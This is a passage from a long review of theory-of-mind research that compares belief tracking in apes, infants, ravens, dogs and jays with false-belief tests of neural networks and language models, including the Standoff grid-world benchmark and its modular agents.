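The actor follows the update rule. It goes to box B if it saw the item there, apart from occasional mistakes, and otherwise picks a box at random. The observer can find out A, B and D, but has to compress them into a summary, Z, before predicting the actor's choice, Y. Quillien and Taylor-Davies look for the way of forming Z that makes

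I(Y; Z | S) as large as possible, while I(A, B, D; Z) ≤ C

I stands for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The first expression measures how much the summary improves the observer's prediction, given that the observer already knows where the item is. The second measures how much information about the events the summary retains, and C is the limit on the observer's capacity.

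In the main example there are three boxes, the actor sees the hiding 20% of the time, and an unseen reassignment happens 5% of the time. The actor therefore knows where the item is in 19% of episodes (0.2 × 0.95). It sees the hiding but misses a reassignment in only 1% of episodes, and in a third of those the item ends up back in the same box.

A calculation with these figures shows why tracking knowledge is attractive. The average information in a summary is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over its states, where p is each state's probability. For a summary that records only whether the actor knows, this is 0.19 × 2.40 + 0.81 × 0.30, or about 0.70 bits. The table compares this summary with two that include beliefs.

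| What the summary records | Possible states | Average information | Episodes it can't predict properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the actor knows | 2 | 0.70 bits | 1% |
| The actor's belief, always | 4 | 1.04 bits | None |
| The actor's belief only after an unseen reassignment, otherwise whether it knows | 5 | 0.80 bits | None |

Always recording the actor's belief takes about 50% more resources than recording its knowledge, but helps in only one episode in a hundred. If the actor knows where the item is, its belief matches what the observer already knows, so recording the belief separately is unnecessary.

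The best summaries that Quillien and Taylor-Davies found follow this pattern, though less neatly. When capacity is low, the observer records mostly whether the actor knows where the item is. It correctly predicts that an actor with knowledge will go to the right box and that an ignorant one could go to any box. When the actor has a false belief, it gives every box an almost equal chance. When the item has returned to its original box, it does worse than an observer that records nothing, because it assumes that the actor no longer knows where the item is. Apes and monkeys had much the same successes and failures in the experiments.

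Observers with more capacity pass all four tests. If unseen changes are rare, they tend towards the last method in the table, recording knowledge by default and beliefs only when necessary. Quillien and Taylor-Davies suggest that human adults may do the same. People can say what someone knows as quickly as what that person believes, and sometimes more quickly. If they first worked out the belief and then checked whether it was true, we would expect judging knowledge to take longer.

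The argument depends on two assumptions. One is that the observer needs no extra effort to know where the item is, because it would keep track of the item anyway. When the researchers removed this assumption, the advantage of tracking knowledge disappeared. The other is that unseen changes are rare, which seems reasonable, but nobody has measured how often they occur in the lives of chimpanzees or children. The model also doesn't reproduce the typical mistake of three-year-olds, who confidently expect a mistaken person to look where the item actually is.

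Even if the model is correct, it doesn't settle whether apes can represent beliefs. An animal may lack the ability, or have it but rarely find it worth using. The second possibility would help explain why apes fail Kaminski's game but seem to pass a test that only requires looking. But it could also explain nearly any mixture of successes and failures, unless researchers can say in advance which tasks leave an ape with enough spare capacity to use the ability.

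### A network that predicts mistaken agents

Artificial agents don't have to share these limits, and an early experiment suggested that a neural network could learn from examples to predict what mistaken agents will do. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built ToMnet, a network that predicts what other agents in grid worlds will do next from their observed movements. One part of the network summarises an agent's behaviour in earlier episodes, another summarises its behaviour in the current one, and a third uses both summaries to make the prediction.

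The researchers tested false belief with agents that could see only part of the grid. An agent had to visit one square before going to its preferred object, and on some trials the objects swapped places when it reached that square. If the agent couldn't see the swap, it kept heading for the object's old position. ToMnet learned to predict this, and also that the agent would change course when it could see the swap.

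ToMnet's result is more interesting than a similar success by Leonardo because nobody had programmed the update rule into ToMnet. But ToMnet was trained on the behavior of agents with restricted views, so it could have learned directly that distant changes don't affect what such agents do. We can't tell from its predictions alone whether it represented the agents' beliefs. Standoff, a more recent grid world based on competitive feeding, tests more directly whether trained agents can handle combinations of events they haven't encountered before.

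### Separating perception from belief in stories

Language models now do well on stories like Maxi's. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models released between 2023 and late 2025 and found that scores on established types of theory-of-mind question clustered between 90% and 100%. A model that fails may have misjudged who saw the chocolate move, or it may have judged that correctly and still got Maxi's belief wrong.

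Chani Jung, Dongkwan Kim and colleagues (2024) tested these steps separately in *Perceptions to Beliefs*. They took existing false-belief stories and conversations, marked which characters had perceived each piece of information, and asked models about both perception and belief. The models usually identified who had perceived what, but were much less reliable at using this to infer what a character believed. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble disregarding information the character lacked. Nora would make this mistake if she remembered that Karl was out of the room but still expected him to look in box 2.

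Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2024) found a way around this problem in *Think Twice*. They first prompt the model to rewrite the story with only the events that a character knows about, then use a second prompt to ask the question about the shortened story. Karl's version leaves out the coin's move to box 2, so in that version the coin is still in box 1. The model can then answer as if the question were about where the coin really is. This substantially improved several models' answers to false-belief questions.

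The method applies the update rule by deleting every event for which v is 0. This deletion is why the method works well, but it also means the model no longer has to track two views when it answers. The method could still fail in the first step, or in stories where a character works out what happened without seeing it.

The median score on CogToM's perception questions was only about 20%, well below the scores for desires and emotions. This seems to contradict the finding that models are good at judging what others perceive, but the questions include Level 2 perspective taking, which is harder than noting who was in the room. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so a median below that suggests that models made a consistent error or that the questions were flawed. Tong's team also had the models answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

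### Beliefs that change over time

*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tests whether models can track a person's beliefs as they change over a long conversation. A language model wrote the conversations. In one, Alex thinks that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns from the manager that it needs 24 hours' notice. The questions ask what Alex believes after the change, what he believed before it, and when he changed his mind.

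On average, six models correctly answered 63.9% of the questions about the current belief and 67.5% of those about when it changed. They correctly answered only 27.7% of the questions about the earlier belief, where guessing would give 25%. Llama 3.3-70B scored highest on these questions, at 40.9%. Llama 3.1-8B scored 12.1%, so it must have consistently chosen a wrong answer, most likely the newer belief.

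The update rule has the same gap, since it overwrites the old belief with the new one. Nora would need a separate history to remember what Karl used to think. But a language model has the whole conversation in its input, so it only needs to find the old belief there. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failure to recent information interfering with older information, as it does in human memory.

The exact figures may be unreliable because a language model wrote the conversations and language models checked the answers, with no human scores for comparison. The six models tested were small or old, and none was a reasoning model. The large gap between current and earlier beliefs is probably real for them, but it is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

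Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested a much wider range of 28 models and had them act on what others believed instead of describing it. In his game, the model and a teammate play against two opponents. Players come and go while others put objects into containers or move them. The model then learns which player must name a container's contents. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model can tell another player what is in the container or ask about it, losing half a point either way, or it can pass without losing any points. Telling a mistaken teammate gains half a point overall, but telling one who is already right loses half a point.

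One set of scenarios contrasts a teammate who stayed in the room and knows the answer with one who left and missed a change. In another set, the teammate always leaves, but in one of the two kinds of scenario he is still right, because nothing changed or because someone reversed the change. A player who informs every teammate who left would get all of the first set right but only half of the second. A player who tracks the teammate's belief would do well on both.

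When models had to act without reasoning first, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the tasks. Ackerman tested some of the more successful models further, and they averaged 89.3% on the set about whether the teammate knew and 64.3% on the set about whether he was right. Always telling a teammate who had left would produce a similar pattern, and Ackerman did find that models tended to speak up when they should have passed.

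Yet six models of the same kind were right 99.7% of the time when Ackerman asked them directly what a teammate falsely believed. When he replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, accuracy on the task where models had scored 64.3% rose to 97.4%. So the models understood the rules and could answer questions about beliefs, but often didn't work out what the teammate believed when they had to choose an action.

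Some models seemed to track beliefs, at least in part. Successful models became less accurate when stories included more changes in what players knew or believed. Extra events that left players' knowledge and beliefs unchanged had no consistent effect on models answering without reasoning. If the models had been relying on superficial features of the text, the length of the story should probably have mattered more.

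The best models were nearly perfect on all the tasks when they used reasoning. Without it, even the most recent models failed when they had left the room themselves and needed to ask what had happened since. They scored about 53% in the further tests, where always asking or always passing would give 50%. Ten human participants did about as well on this task as on the others. The models were therefore better at recognising that a teammate might have missed something than that they might have done so themselves, although the update rule is the same for both.

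## Ruling out simpler explanations: the behaviour-rule problem and self-experience tests

Most of the animal results so far have two explanations. The animal may work out what its rival sees, or it may follow a behaviour rule. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes, Daniel Povinelli and Derek Penn have long pressed this objection. It applies even to careful experiments, because of the following argument:

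1. Nobody can observe another agent's seeing. A subject has to infer it from something visible, such as open eyes, a head turned towards the food, or clear space in between.
2. If agents that see food tend to take it, then these visible cues also tend to come before an agent takes food.
3. A subject can therefore learn to go straight from the cues to the outcome, without ever thinking that the agent sees anything.
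4. Whenever the cues are present, this subject will act just like one that does think so.

In competitive feeding tests, a subordinate chimpanzee that thinks the dominant can see a piece of food will leave that piece alone, but so will one that has learned to avoid food when nothing stands between the food and a dominant's eyes. Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk proposed a rule of this kind, known as the "evil eye" hypothesis. Shutting the dominant's door before the subordinate chooses doesn't refute it, because the subordinate may remember where the dominant was looking earlier.

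The behaviour-rule objection rules out a great many experimental designs, but not all of them. A rule has to come from the subject's own learning or from the evolution of its species, so step 3 fails if the subject meets a cue that neither it nor its ancestors could have connected with how others behave. An experiment using such a cue could separate the two explanations, although some theorists doubt that any experiment could, as Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) point out in *The goggles experiment*.

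Andrew Whiten has suggested that a better design should look for an intervening variable, a single internal state that combines several cues and affects several behaviours. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) adopts this criterion. Suppose four cues each indicate that a rival can see, and each should change five kinds of behaviour. Direct rules would require 4 × 5 = 20 links, but an animal that first combines the cues into one state needs only 4 + 5 = 9. If it then learns a new cue, it needs one more link instead of five, and all five behaviours should change at once. An intervening variable needn't be a thought about minds, but an animal that has one isn't just following a list of separate rules.

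### The goggles test and infants with blindfolds

Heyes proposed the basic form of the self-experience test in 1998, and Povinelli and Vonk later refined it. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look the same from outside except for the colour of their rims. It can see out of one pair but not the other. It then meets two people, each wearing one of the pairs, and can beg from either. The chimpanzee can tell the pairs apart by rim colour, but it has never watched anyone wear them, so it can't have learned how wearers behave. It knows only what each pair did to its own sight.

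Meltzoff and Brooks, in *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others* (2008), used black cloth instead of goggles. An experimenter repeatedly held the cloth in front of an infant's eyes while the infant looked at a toy. Later she wore a cloth blindfold and turned her head towards one of two objects. On each of four trials, infants scored +1 if they looked first at the same object, −1 if they looked first at the other, and 0 if they looked at neither. The table shows the average totals.

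| Age | Experienced opaque cloth | Experienced see-through cloth | Only played with the cloth on a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (96 infants) | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 18 months (72 infants) | 0.12 | 1.04 | 0.33 |

Twelve-month-olds normally follow a blindfolded adult's gaze as if she could see. Those who had experienced the opaque cloth did this less than the other two groups. But the see-through cloth had a window cut in it and the adult's blindfold didn't, so the two groups with cloth over their eyes weren't perfectly matched.

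The experiment with 18-month-olds, mentioned earlier, is stronger evidence because it used a see-through cloth that looked opaque. Infants of this age no longer follow a blindfolded adult's gaze, but those who had looked through the cloth did. A rule learned at home, such as "people with covered eyes aren't looking at anything", predicts that they wouldn't.

Meltzoff and Brooks accept that the infants may have learned something about the cloth and nothing about the adult's mind. The infants may have attributed an experience to her, learned that one can or can't see through the cloth, or learned how a viewer, a barrier and an object must be arranged for the viewer to see the object. Meltzoff and Brooks think the last explanation has special merit. An even simpler explanation is that infants who kept losing sight of toys when the cloth came up stopped expecting toys when it appeared, and so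 looked around less. That might lower the opaque group's score, but it doesn't easily explain why the trick-cloth group did better than infants who had only played with the cloth on a table.

In 2011, Senju's group combined the blindfolds with a false-belief test for 36 infants aged 18 months. In a video, a puppet put a toy in a box while an actor watched. The actor then put on a blindfold, and the puppet took the toy away. Of the 18 infants who had experienced an opaque blindfold, 14 looked first at the window through which the actor would reach for that box. Only 6 of the 18 who had experienced a trick blindfold did so, which makes sense if they thought the actor had seen the puppet take the toy.

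Heyes suggested that the infants who knew the blindfold was opaque may have found it more distracting and missed the toy's removal. They would then have looked towards the box because they themselves thought the toy was still there. The experiment also depends on anticipatory looks, which did not distinguish knowledge from ignorance in the much larger sample of toddlers in ManyBabies 2.

### Chimpanzees, masks and lids

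Karg and colleagues first tried to copy the infant experiment with 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. They used masks shaped like hand mirrors, and each chimpanzee spent eight minutes learning about an opaque mask on one day and a see-through one on another. The experimenter then held a mask to her face and turned towards one of two cameras. The chimpanzees looked at that camera on about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had experienced.

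Karg and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may follow gaze too quickly and automatically to take the mask into account, but this can't be the whole explanation. In an earlier study by Okamoto-Barth, Call and Tomasello, chimpanzees followed a person's gaze on about 60% of trials when she looked through a window, but on only about 30% when she faced an opaque barrier. So they can adjust their gaze following when the obstacle is familiar and stands some way from the person's face.

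In the second experiment, a chimpanzee competed with an experimenter who sat opposite. It could steal banana from either of two boxes, but she pulled the food away if she saw its hand. One box had an opaque lid. The other had a lid of black fly screen, which the chimpanzee could see through only when the lid was open. The experimenter could see through the screen even when the lid was closed. Both lids looked opaque to the chimpanzee when it chose, so it had to use what it had learned when they were open.

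The 18 chimpanzees chose the opaque box on about 56% of trials, which is between one and two choices more than half over 24 trials. This was slightly but significantly above chance (p = 0.036). They chose it about as often when the second lid was plainly transparent. In a control with the opaque and transparent lids, they showed no preference when the experimenter left the room.

The chimpanzees could have learned to choose the opaque box because it was always the successful choice, but they did no better in the second session than in the first. However, Karg and colleagues didn't run the control with the screen lid, so they can't rule out that the chimpanzees disliked the screen.

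The individual results are not encouraging either, because they show no sign that some chimpanzees understood the problem and others didn't. Ten chose the opaque box more than half the time when the alternative was transparent, and ten did so when the alternative was the screen, but only six did both. If success in one condition had nothing to do with success in the other, we would expect five or six to do both. With such a small effect, though, a difference between the animals would be hard to detect.

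### Apes and a cloth barrier

The apes that anticipated a mistaken actor's search in the films could have been using a simple rule that agents look for things where they last saw them. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues therefore introduced 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans to one of two barriers covered in white cloth, which looked the same from a distance. Up close, the cloth was see-through for 24 of the apes and opaque for the other 23.

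All the apes then watched the same film. A figure in an ape costume hid an object in one of two boxes while an actor watched. The actor went behind a white barrier, and the costumed figure moved the object to the other box and then took it away. The actor came back and reached between the boxes for six seconds. An ape that thought the barrier was opaque should have expected the actor to search the first box, but one that thought the actor could see through it should have had no particular expectation, because he would know that the object was gone.

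Kano and colleagues measured this with the score

(time on first box − time on other box) / (time on first box + time on other box)

which is 1 if an ape looks only at the first box and −1 if it looks only at the other. The score was above zero for the apes that knew the barrier as opaque (p = 0.019) and didn't differ clearly from zero for the others. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.033). Since everyone saw the same film, nothing in the actor's behaviour can explain it. Heyes's point about distraction doesn't work well here, because both groups paid equal attention to the barrier and to the object's movements.

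Still, the statistical evidence is thin. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during the reach, and their first looks didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.46). Kano and colleagues had also considered testing each ape with both kinds of barrier, one of them black. They dropped the black barriers because one chimpanzee was afraid and the see-through black version was hard to see through, and they analysed only the data from the white ones. These reasons are sensible, but when the p-value is 0.033, even a justified change of plan weakens the evidence.

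The sceptic can also update the rule: agents search in the last place to which they had an unblocked line of sight. The apes would know from their own experience whether this barrier blocks lines of sight, and could then use the rule to predict where the agent will search.

### Ravens at a peephole, and dogs

Ravens hide food and steal what others have hidden. When another raven is watching, they finish hiding their food sooner and return less often to improve the hiding place. Bugnyar and colleagues taught ravens to look through a peephole and watch a person in the next room hide cheese, which the birds could then go and find. Later, nine of the ravens were given food of their own to hide. The windows between the rooms were shut, one peephole was open, and a loudspeaker played the sounds of a raven next door. No bird was there, so the ravens had no gaze to read.

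The ravens finished caching sooner than when they could hear real ravens behind closed windows and closed peepholes (p = 0.012), and they went back less often to improve their caches (p = 0.024). A new cue had changed two different behaviours at once, as Whiten's criterion requires.

However, these conditions differed in two ways: the peephole was now open, and the sounds were now recorded. Bugnyar and colleagues argue that strange sounds would have made the ravens generally cautious, whereas they still went back to inspect their caches. But no trial combined an open peephole with silence. During training, an open peephole had meant there was cheese next door, and a raven might have hurried for that reason.

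The ravens also didn't reliably hide their food out of the peephole's view. On average they made 2.78 caches out of view and 1.78 in view, which isn't a significant difference. At most, they treated the open peephole as a sign that another bird might be watching, without working out what it could see.

Dogs have failed a similar test. They are good at noticing whether a person's eyes are open or a barrier blocks her view, but these are visible cues. In *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) tested 92 pet dogs with two tunnels of different colours, one containing a transparent screen and the other an opaque one. The dogs could learn about the screens from one end of the room but couldn't see them from the other. In the first experiment, 23 of 32 dogs went first to the tunnel with the transparent screen when they had a reason to look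 through it, so most seem to have remembered which tunnel was which.

Even so, the dogs were no more likely to follow an experimenter's gaze through the transparent screen than through the opaque one. In the second experiment, dogs didn't prefer to steal food that the opaque screen hid from the experimenter. Because the dogs remembered the screens, this failure is more informative than most. It suggests that dogs' success in other tests depends on cues they can see.

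### Seeing as a clear line

Gergely Csibra argued in 1998 that an animal could get a perfect score on a self-experience test while treating seeing as a purely physical relation, an unobstructed line from the eyes to an object. It could learn from its own experience that a cloth or a lid blocks such lines, then rely on familiar rules about what agents do when a line is clear. Csibra would want evidence that the animal thinks of seeing as producing a representation in the other's mind.

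Even on this version of the objection, the animal has to discover a property of the barrier through its own sight, remember it, and apply it to someone else in a situation it has never observed. That would meet the panel of specialists' definition of Level 1 perspective taking, but it wouldn't show that the animal attributes experiences. Kano and colleagues cite mirror experiments as evidence against Csibra's reading, because a mirror separates what a person sees from the direct line of her gaze.

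Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill propose a middle position, in which infants, and perhaps other animals, have a minimal system that records which objects an agent has encountered and where. Such a system could handle both barriers and moved objects, but not mistakes about identity, such as failing to recognise Superman as Clark Kent. None of these self-experience tests involved such a mistake.

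### Turning the simpler explanation into a program

Another way to compare explanations is to write them as explicit models and check which ones reproduce the data. Horschler and colleagues did this in 2023 with seven models of primate perspective taking. In 2012, van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk modelled western scrub jays in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*. These jays often move their food in private after another bird has watched them hide it, which would make sense if they knew what the other bird had seen.

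Sceptics had explained the jays' behaviour by learned rules, but Michael Tomasello and Josep Call complained that such accounts need a new rule for almost every result. The simulated jays have only one learned rule about other birds, which is to hide food far from onlookers. The rest follows from stress and faulty memory:

- An onlooker makes the bird anxious, so it sometimes digs up a worm it has just buried and buries it elsewhere.
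- It now remembers more hiding places than there are worms.
- Hours later, alone, it searches some of these places and finds them empty.
- These failures cause more stress, which makes it bury worms again.

The bird decides whether to rebury a worm by calculating

risk = F / (F + S)

where F is the total strength of its memories of failed searches in that tray, and S is the same for successful ones. Recent and frequent events leave stronger memories. The bird reburies the worm if the risk is above 0.6. If F is 7 and S is 3, for example, the risk is 0.7 and the worm moves.

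At this point the simulated jay had no record of whether another bird had watched it. Yet like real jays, it moved more food after hiding it in front of an onlooker than after hiding it alone, more after a dominant onlooker than a subordinate one, and proportionally more from the tray that had been close to the onlooker. The simulation shows that behaviour can look like protection against thieves even when the bird isn't thinking about thieves. Its fit to the data is less impressive, because van der Vaart and colleagues tuned several of the model's settings to the original experiments and assumed that dominant onlookers cause more stress.

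A better reason to value the model is that its predictions could turn out false. Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested it with eight jays. In one experiment, each jay hid marked peanuts in the same tray twice, once with an onlooker and once alone. The jays later moved more of the peanuts they had hidden in front of the onlooker than of those they had hidden alone (p = 0.010). The model cannot produce this difference because it ties stress to the tray as a whole.

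In another experiment, Thom and Clayton secretly emptied the tray. According to the model, the stress of finding nothing should make a jay hide more food, but the jays hid about as much as they did after a session in which they had nothing to hide. They avoided the emptied tray, so they had evidently noticed the loss.

These results count against stress as the explanation, but they don't show that jays think about what others see. A jay could have learned to move any food it had hidden in front of another bird. Nicky Clayton and Nathan Emery had reported that only jays with experience of stealing moved their food, as if they expected other birds to steal too. Van der Vaart and colleagues suggest instead that only the jays that had stolen had learned that experimenters move trays between cages, so only they had reason to worry about a neighbour.

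Sometimes the behaviour itself is in doubt. In *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021) ran five experiments, including replications, on Eurasian jays, relatives of the scrub jay that had reportedly preferred to hide food out of an onlooker's view. They found little sign of this preference. Thom and Clayton did replicate the original scrub jay finding, but samples in this field are so small that it makes sense to replicate an effect before arguing about its cause.

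### When the training history is on record

The sceptics' argument is strong largely because nobody knows an animal's whole past. No one recorded what Hare's chimpanzees had learned about dominants while growing up, so they may have learned a rule that was enough to pass the test. With a trained network, researchers can check what it saw in training. Labash's agents had been trained on the same arrangements used in the test, which supports the sceptics' explanation.

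The same kind of record would allow a strict self-experience test. The test could use a grid world with screens in ten colours, some of which block sight. During training, the agent sees eight of the colours both in front of itself and in front of the dominant. It sees purple and orange screens only in front of itself, and finds that purple blocks its view and orange doesn't. The dominant then stands behind a purple or orange screen for the first time, with food on the other side. The agent should take the food if the screen is purple and leave it if the screen is orange.

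The agent needs the first eight colours to learn that what blocks its own view also blocks the dominant's, because a network has no built-in link between its own sight and another agent's. Researchers could then search the training log to confirm that the agent had never seen the dominant behind a purple or orange screen, which they could never do for a chimpanzee.

Csibra could still object that the network had only learned which screens make food safe. But researchers can also test Whiten's idea directly in a network. They could find internal activity that encodes whether the dominant sees the food, copy it from one episode into another, as Prakash's team did with Llama, and check which responses change. If the agent's route, choice of food and timing all change, they probably depend on a shared internal state. If only one changes, separate rules are more likely.

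For large language models and vision-language models, knowing the whole history is possible mostly in theory, because companies rarely publish their training data and there is far too much of it to check by hand. The data almost certainly includes many descriptions of blindfolds and one-way mirrors, and probably of the goggles test itself. A model that correctly predicts who can see through a mirrored visor may therefore be drawing on what people have written about visors. A fairer test would use an invented material and require the model to discover from its own camera images whether the material blocks the view.

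## Whether trained agents carry the skill to new situations

An agent that has practised every situation in its test, as Labash's grid-world agents had, can pass by remembering what to do in each one. To find out whether an agent has learned something more general, researchers have to test it in situations that need the same inference but never came up in training. These transfer tests also help with the behaviour-rule problem, because a rule that merely fits the training situations will usually fail in new ones.

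### Three stages of competitive feeding

In 2007, Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli argued that competitive feeding, as Hare's team had run it, couldn't reveal whether an animal has theory of mind. They described two better tests. One was a version of the goggles test. The other kept the competition over food but divided it into three stages, as Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2022) explain in *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind*:

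1. The subject chooses between a large and a small treat with no rival present, and learns to take the large one.
2. A dominant rival joins in. It knows where both treats are and always goes for the large one, so the subject has to learn to take the small one.
3. The subject faces at least eight new situations, in several of which the rival has missed something.

A subject could pass the first two stages with the rule "take the large treat when alone and the small one when there is a rival". Penn and Povinelli designed the third stage to defeat rules like this. In one situation, the rival watches the small treat go into its box but not the large one, so it will go for the small treat, and the subject can have the large one.

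Michelson's team turned this design into a grid world called Standoff. Each rival follows a script that records where it has seen treats and goes for the best one recorded, so blocking its view changes what it does. Michelson (2023), in *Theory of Mind*, reports that early attempts with standard reinforcement learning methods produced agents that could find their way around, but none that did consistently well on the tasks about the rival's knowledge.

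*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024), the published benchmark, tested networks that didn't have to walk anywhere. The player and the rival face each other across five boxes. A large treat and a small treat go into boxes one after the other, followed by up to two swaps, which either exchange the treats or move one to an empty box. The player sees everything, but an opaque wall sometimes blocks the rival's view. The network receives five snapshots of these events and has to select the box the player should choose.

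The rival is closer to the boxes, so it wins if both choose the same box. It goes for the large treat if it thinks it knows where it is, and otherwise for the small one. If it has seen neither treat, it goes to the nearest box.

The rival can see zero, one or two of the placements. There can also be zero, one or two swaps, and the rival can see all, some or none of them, which makes six possibilities. Together these give 3 × 6 = 18 combinations. Varying details such as which treat comes first and which one moves produces 296 orders of events. Varying the timings and boxes, and whether the rival is present, brings the total to 47,040 trials.

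### A doubly false belief

One of the harder trials goes like this, with the boxes numbered 1 to 5.

| Event | Rival's view | Large treat is in | Small treat is in | What the rival believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large treat goes into a box | Blocked | 1 | Not placed yet | Nothing about any treat |
| Small treat goes into a box | Clear | 1 | 4 | Small treat in 4, no other treat |
| The treats change places | Blocked | 4 | 1 | Small treat in 4, no other treat |

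The rival falsely believes that the small treat is in box 4 and that there is no other treat. It therefore goes to box 4, which actually holds the large treat. The player would lose a race to that box, so it should take the small treat from box 1.

A player that tracked only whether the rival knows where the large treat is would get this trial wrong, because it would conclude that the rival doesn't know and go for the large treat. But a player that had learned nothing beyond the second stage would get it right, because it always takes the small treat when there is a rival. Even a complicated trial therefore proves little on its own, and it is more informative to compare trials that differ in only one event.

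| Did the rival see the large treat go into box 1? | Did the treats then change places unseen? | Rival goes to | Player should take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Box 1 (large treat) | Small treat |
| No | No | Box 4 (small treat) | Large treat |
| Yes | Yes | Box 1 (now the small treat) | Large treat |
| No | Yes | Box 4 (now the large treat) | Small treat |

To choose correctly in all four cases, a player has to combine what the rival saw with whether the treats were swapped afterwards. With only one of these facts, either treat could be the right choice. If the treats have changed places, the player should take the large one when the rival saw it and leave it when the rival didn't, which is the opposite of what it should do when they haven't moved.

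### What the networks learned

Michelson's team trained a network of the same general kind as Labash's, with no special component for dealing with other agents. They sorted the trials into nine kinds according to whether the rival had a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat. They sorted the trials without a rival in the same way, by what a rival would have believed.

The networks reached at least 97% accuracy on the kinds of trial they had trained on, including the full set. So a fairly simple network can learn all of Standoff if it trains on all of it. But each network trained on 1.28 million examples, which for the full set is about 27 passes through every trial, so the high scores could come largely from memory.

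To imitate the first two stages, the team trained networks on all the trials without a rival, plus those in which the rival knew where both treats were. These networks did badly when the rival had missed something. In general, the networks were almost perfect on new kinds of trial if the correct treat was the same size as in training, and poor if it wasn't. We would expect this pattern from networks that followed the rule "take the large treat when alone and the small one when there is a rival".

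This rule was reasonable for the network to learn, since nothing in its training contradicted it. Unlike a chimpanzee, the network had never encountered a rival whose view mattered. Its failure shows that the first two stages don't teach an untrained network about seeing, but Penn and Povinelli intended them only to check that an animal understood the game.

A more informative result comes from networks that Michelson's team trained on three kinds of rival at once: those that were right about both treats, wrong about both, or unaware of both. These networks had plenty of evidence that a rival's beliefs matter. Yet when a rival had different kinds of belief about the two treats, the networks again did well where the right size of treat was similar to what they had learned and badly elsewhere.

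The team also trained networks on just one kind of trial without a rival. Most did poorly on the other kinds without a rival, even though these require no understanding of minds and the right answer is always to take the large treat. These networks had apparently not learned to follow a treat through an unfamiliar series of moves. Even the networks trained on the full set did worst on trials in which the two treats swapped places and then swapped back.

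Michelson and colleagues conclude that the network tends to learn "shallow mechanical patterns" instead of making accurate inferences. That seems right, but some of the poor transfer evidently happens because the network loses track of objects, and an overall score can't show how much.

### Taking the agent apart

Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda (2025), in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, divided the player into modules to find out which part of the task fails to transfer. Perception modules identify where the treats are at each step and whether a wall blocks the view. A belief module uses this information to estimate where each treat is at the end, and a decision module chooses a box. The player has one set of modules for itself and another for predicting the rival, and the rival's predicted choice feeds into the player's decision.

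The researchers first wrote rules for every module by hand. This version made no mistakes, so the modules together cover everything the task requires. They then replaced one module at a time with a small neural network, which learned only from whether the player's final choice was right and was never given what the rival had seen, believed or chosen.

They arranged the trials in four sets:

- **Solo:** there is no rival.
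- **Informed:** the rival knows where both treats are.
- **Simple:** the rival has missed the placement of the large treat or of both treats, and sees no swaps.
- **Complex:** everything else, including all the false beliefs.

The researchers trained the player on the first set and added the others in order, so they could stop at any point and test it on the sets it hadn't practised.

Modules for the player's own perception transferred almost perfectly, even from Solo trials. The module for the player's own beliefs transferred less well, at 88%. After training that included the Simple trials, learned modules for the rival's beliefs and for the treats the rival could see also worked on Complex trials. The module that determined when the rival's view was blocked transferred worst. When it had trained only on simpler trials, the player scored between 40% and 52% on Complex trials.

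The best comparison is 50%, rather than the 20% that guessing among all five boxes would give. The rival can take only one treat, so the right box always contains the other. A player that knows where both treats are, as this one did, could score 50% by choosing between them at random. The learned module therefore seems to have contributed little or nothing on the hardest trials.

This is surprising, because the module only has to register whether there is a wall in front of the rival. But training does little to reinforce this. On Solo trials, the module's output makes no difference. On Informed trials, it can always output that the rival sees everything, because even a rival that has missed something ends up with correct beliefs. Only the Simple trials penalise this shortcut, and they cover a narrow range of events. The module also reads all five steps together, so it can treat a wall at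 the second step differently from one at the fourth. Michelson's team didn't test other designs for the modules, but suggested that networks built for sequences might transfer better.

When the training included Complex trials, every configuration learned the whole task except the player that had to learn all of its perception of the rival at once. So most of the networks could represent the right answer, but they didn't learn it from simpler trials alone.

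### Simulation theory and shared modules

The modular player predicts its rival with a copy of the mechanism it uses for itself. This is the central idea of simulation theory, the view that people understand others by imagining themselves in the other person's place and using their own mind to simulate that person's. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) traces the theory to Robert Gordon's 1986 work. The main alternative, called "theory theory", is that children develop something like a scientific theory of how minds work and revise it when its predictions fail.

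Simulation theory is appealingly simple, because anyone who can form beliefs and make decisions already has most of what it requires. This could explain how young children understand others before they seem capable of anything like scientific theorising. Supporters also cite mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal does something and when it watches another do it, though these are better evidence about understanding actions than about understanding beliefs. Simulation theory also inspired Wilf's method for language models, which cuts a story down to what one character knows.

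If the theory is right, an agent that uses the same modules for itself and its rival should handle new situations better, because everything it learns about its own mind also applies to the rival's. Michelson's team compared three arrangements. In the "split" version, the modules for self and rival learned separately. In the other two, the modules were identical, but the "shared" version learned from both roles and the "detached" version learned only from the agent's own role.

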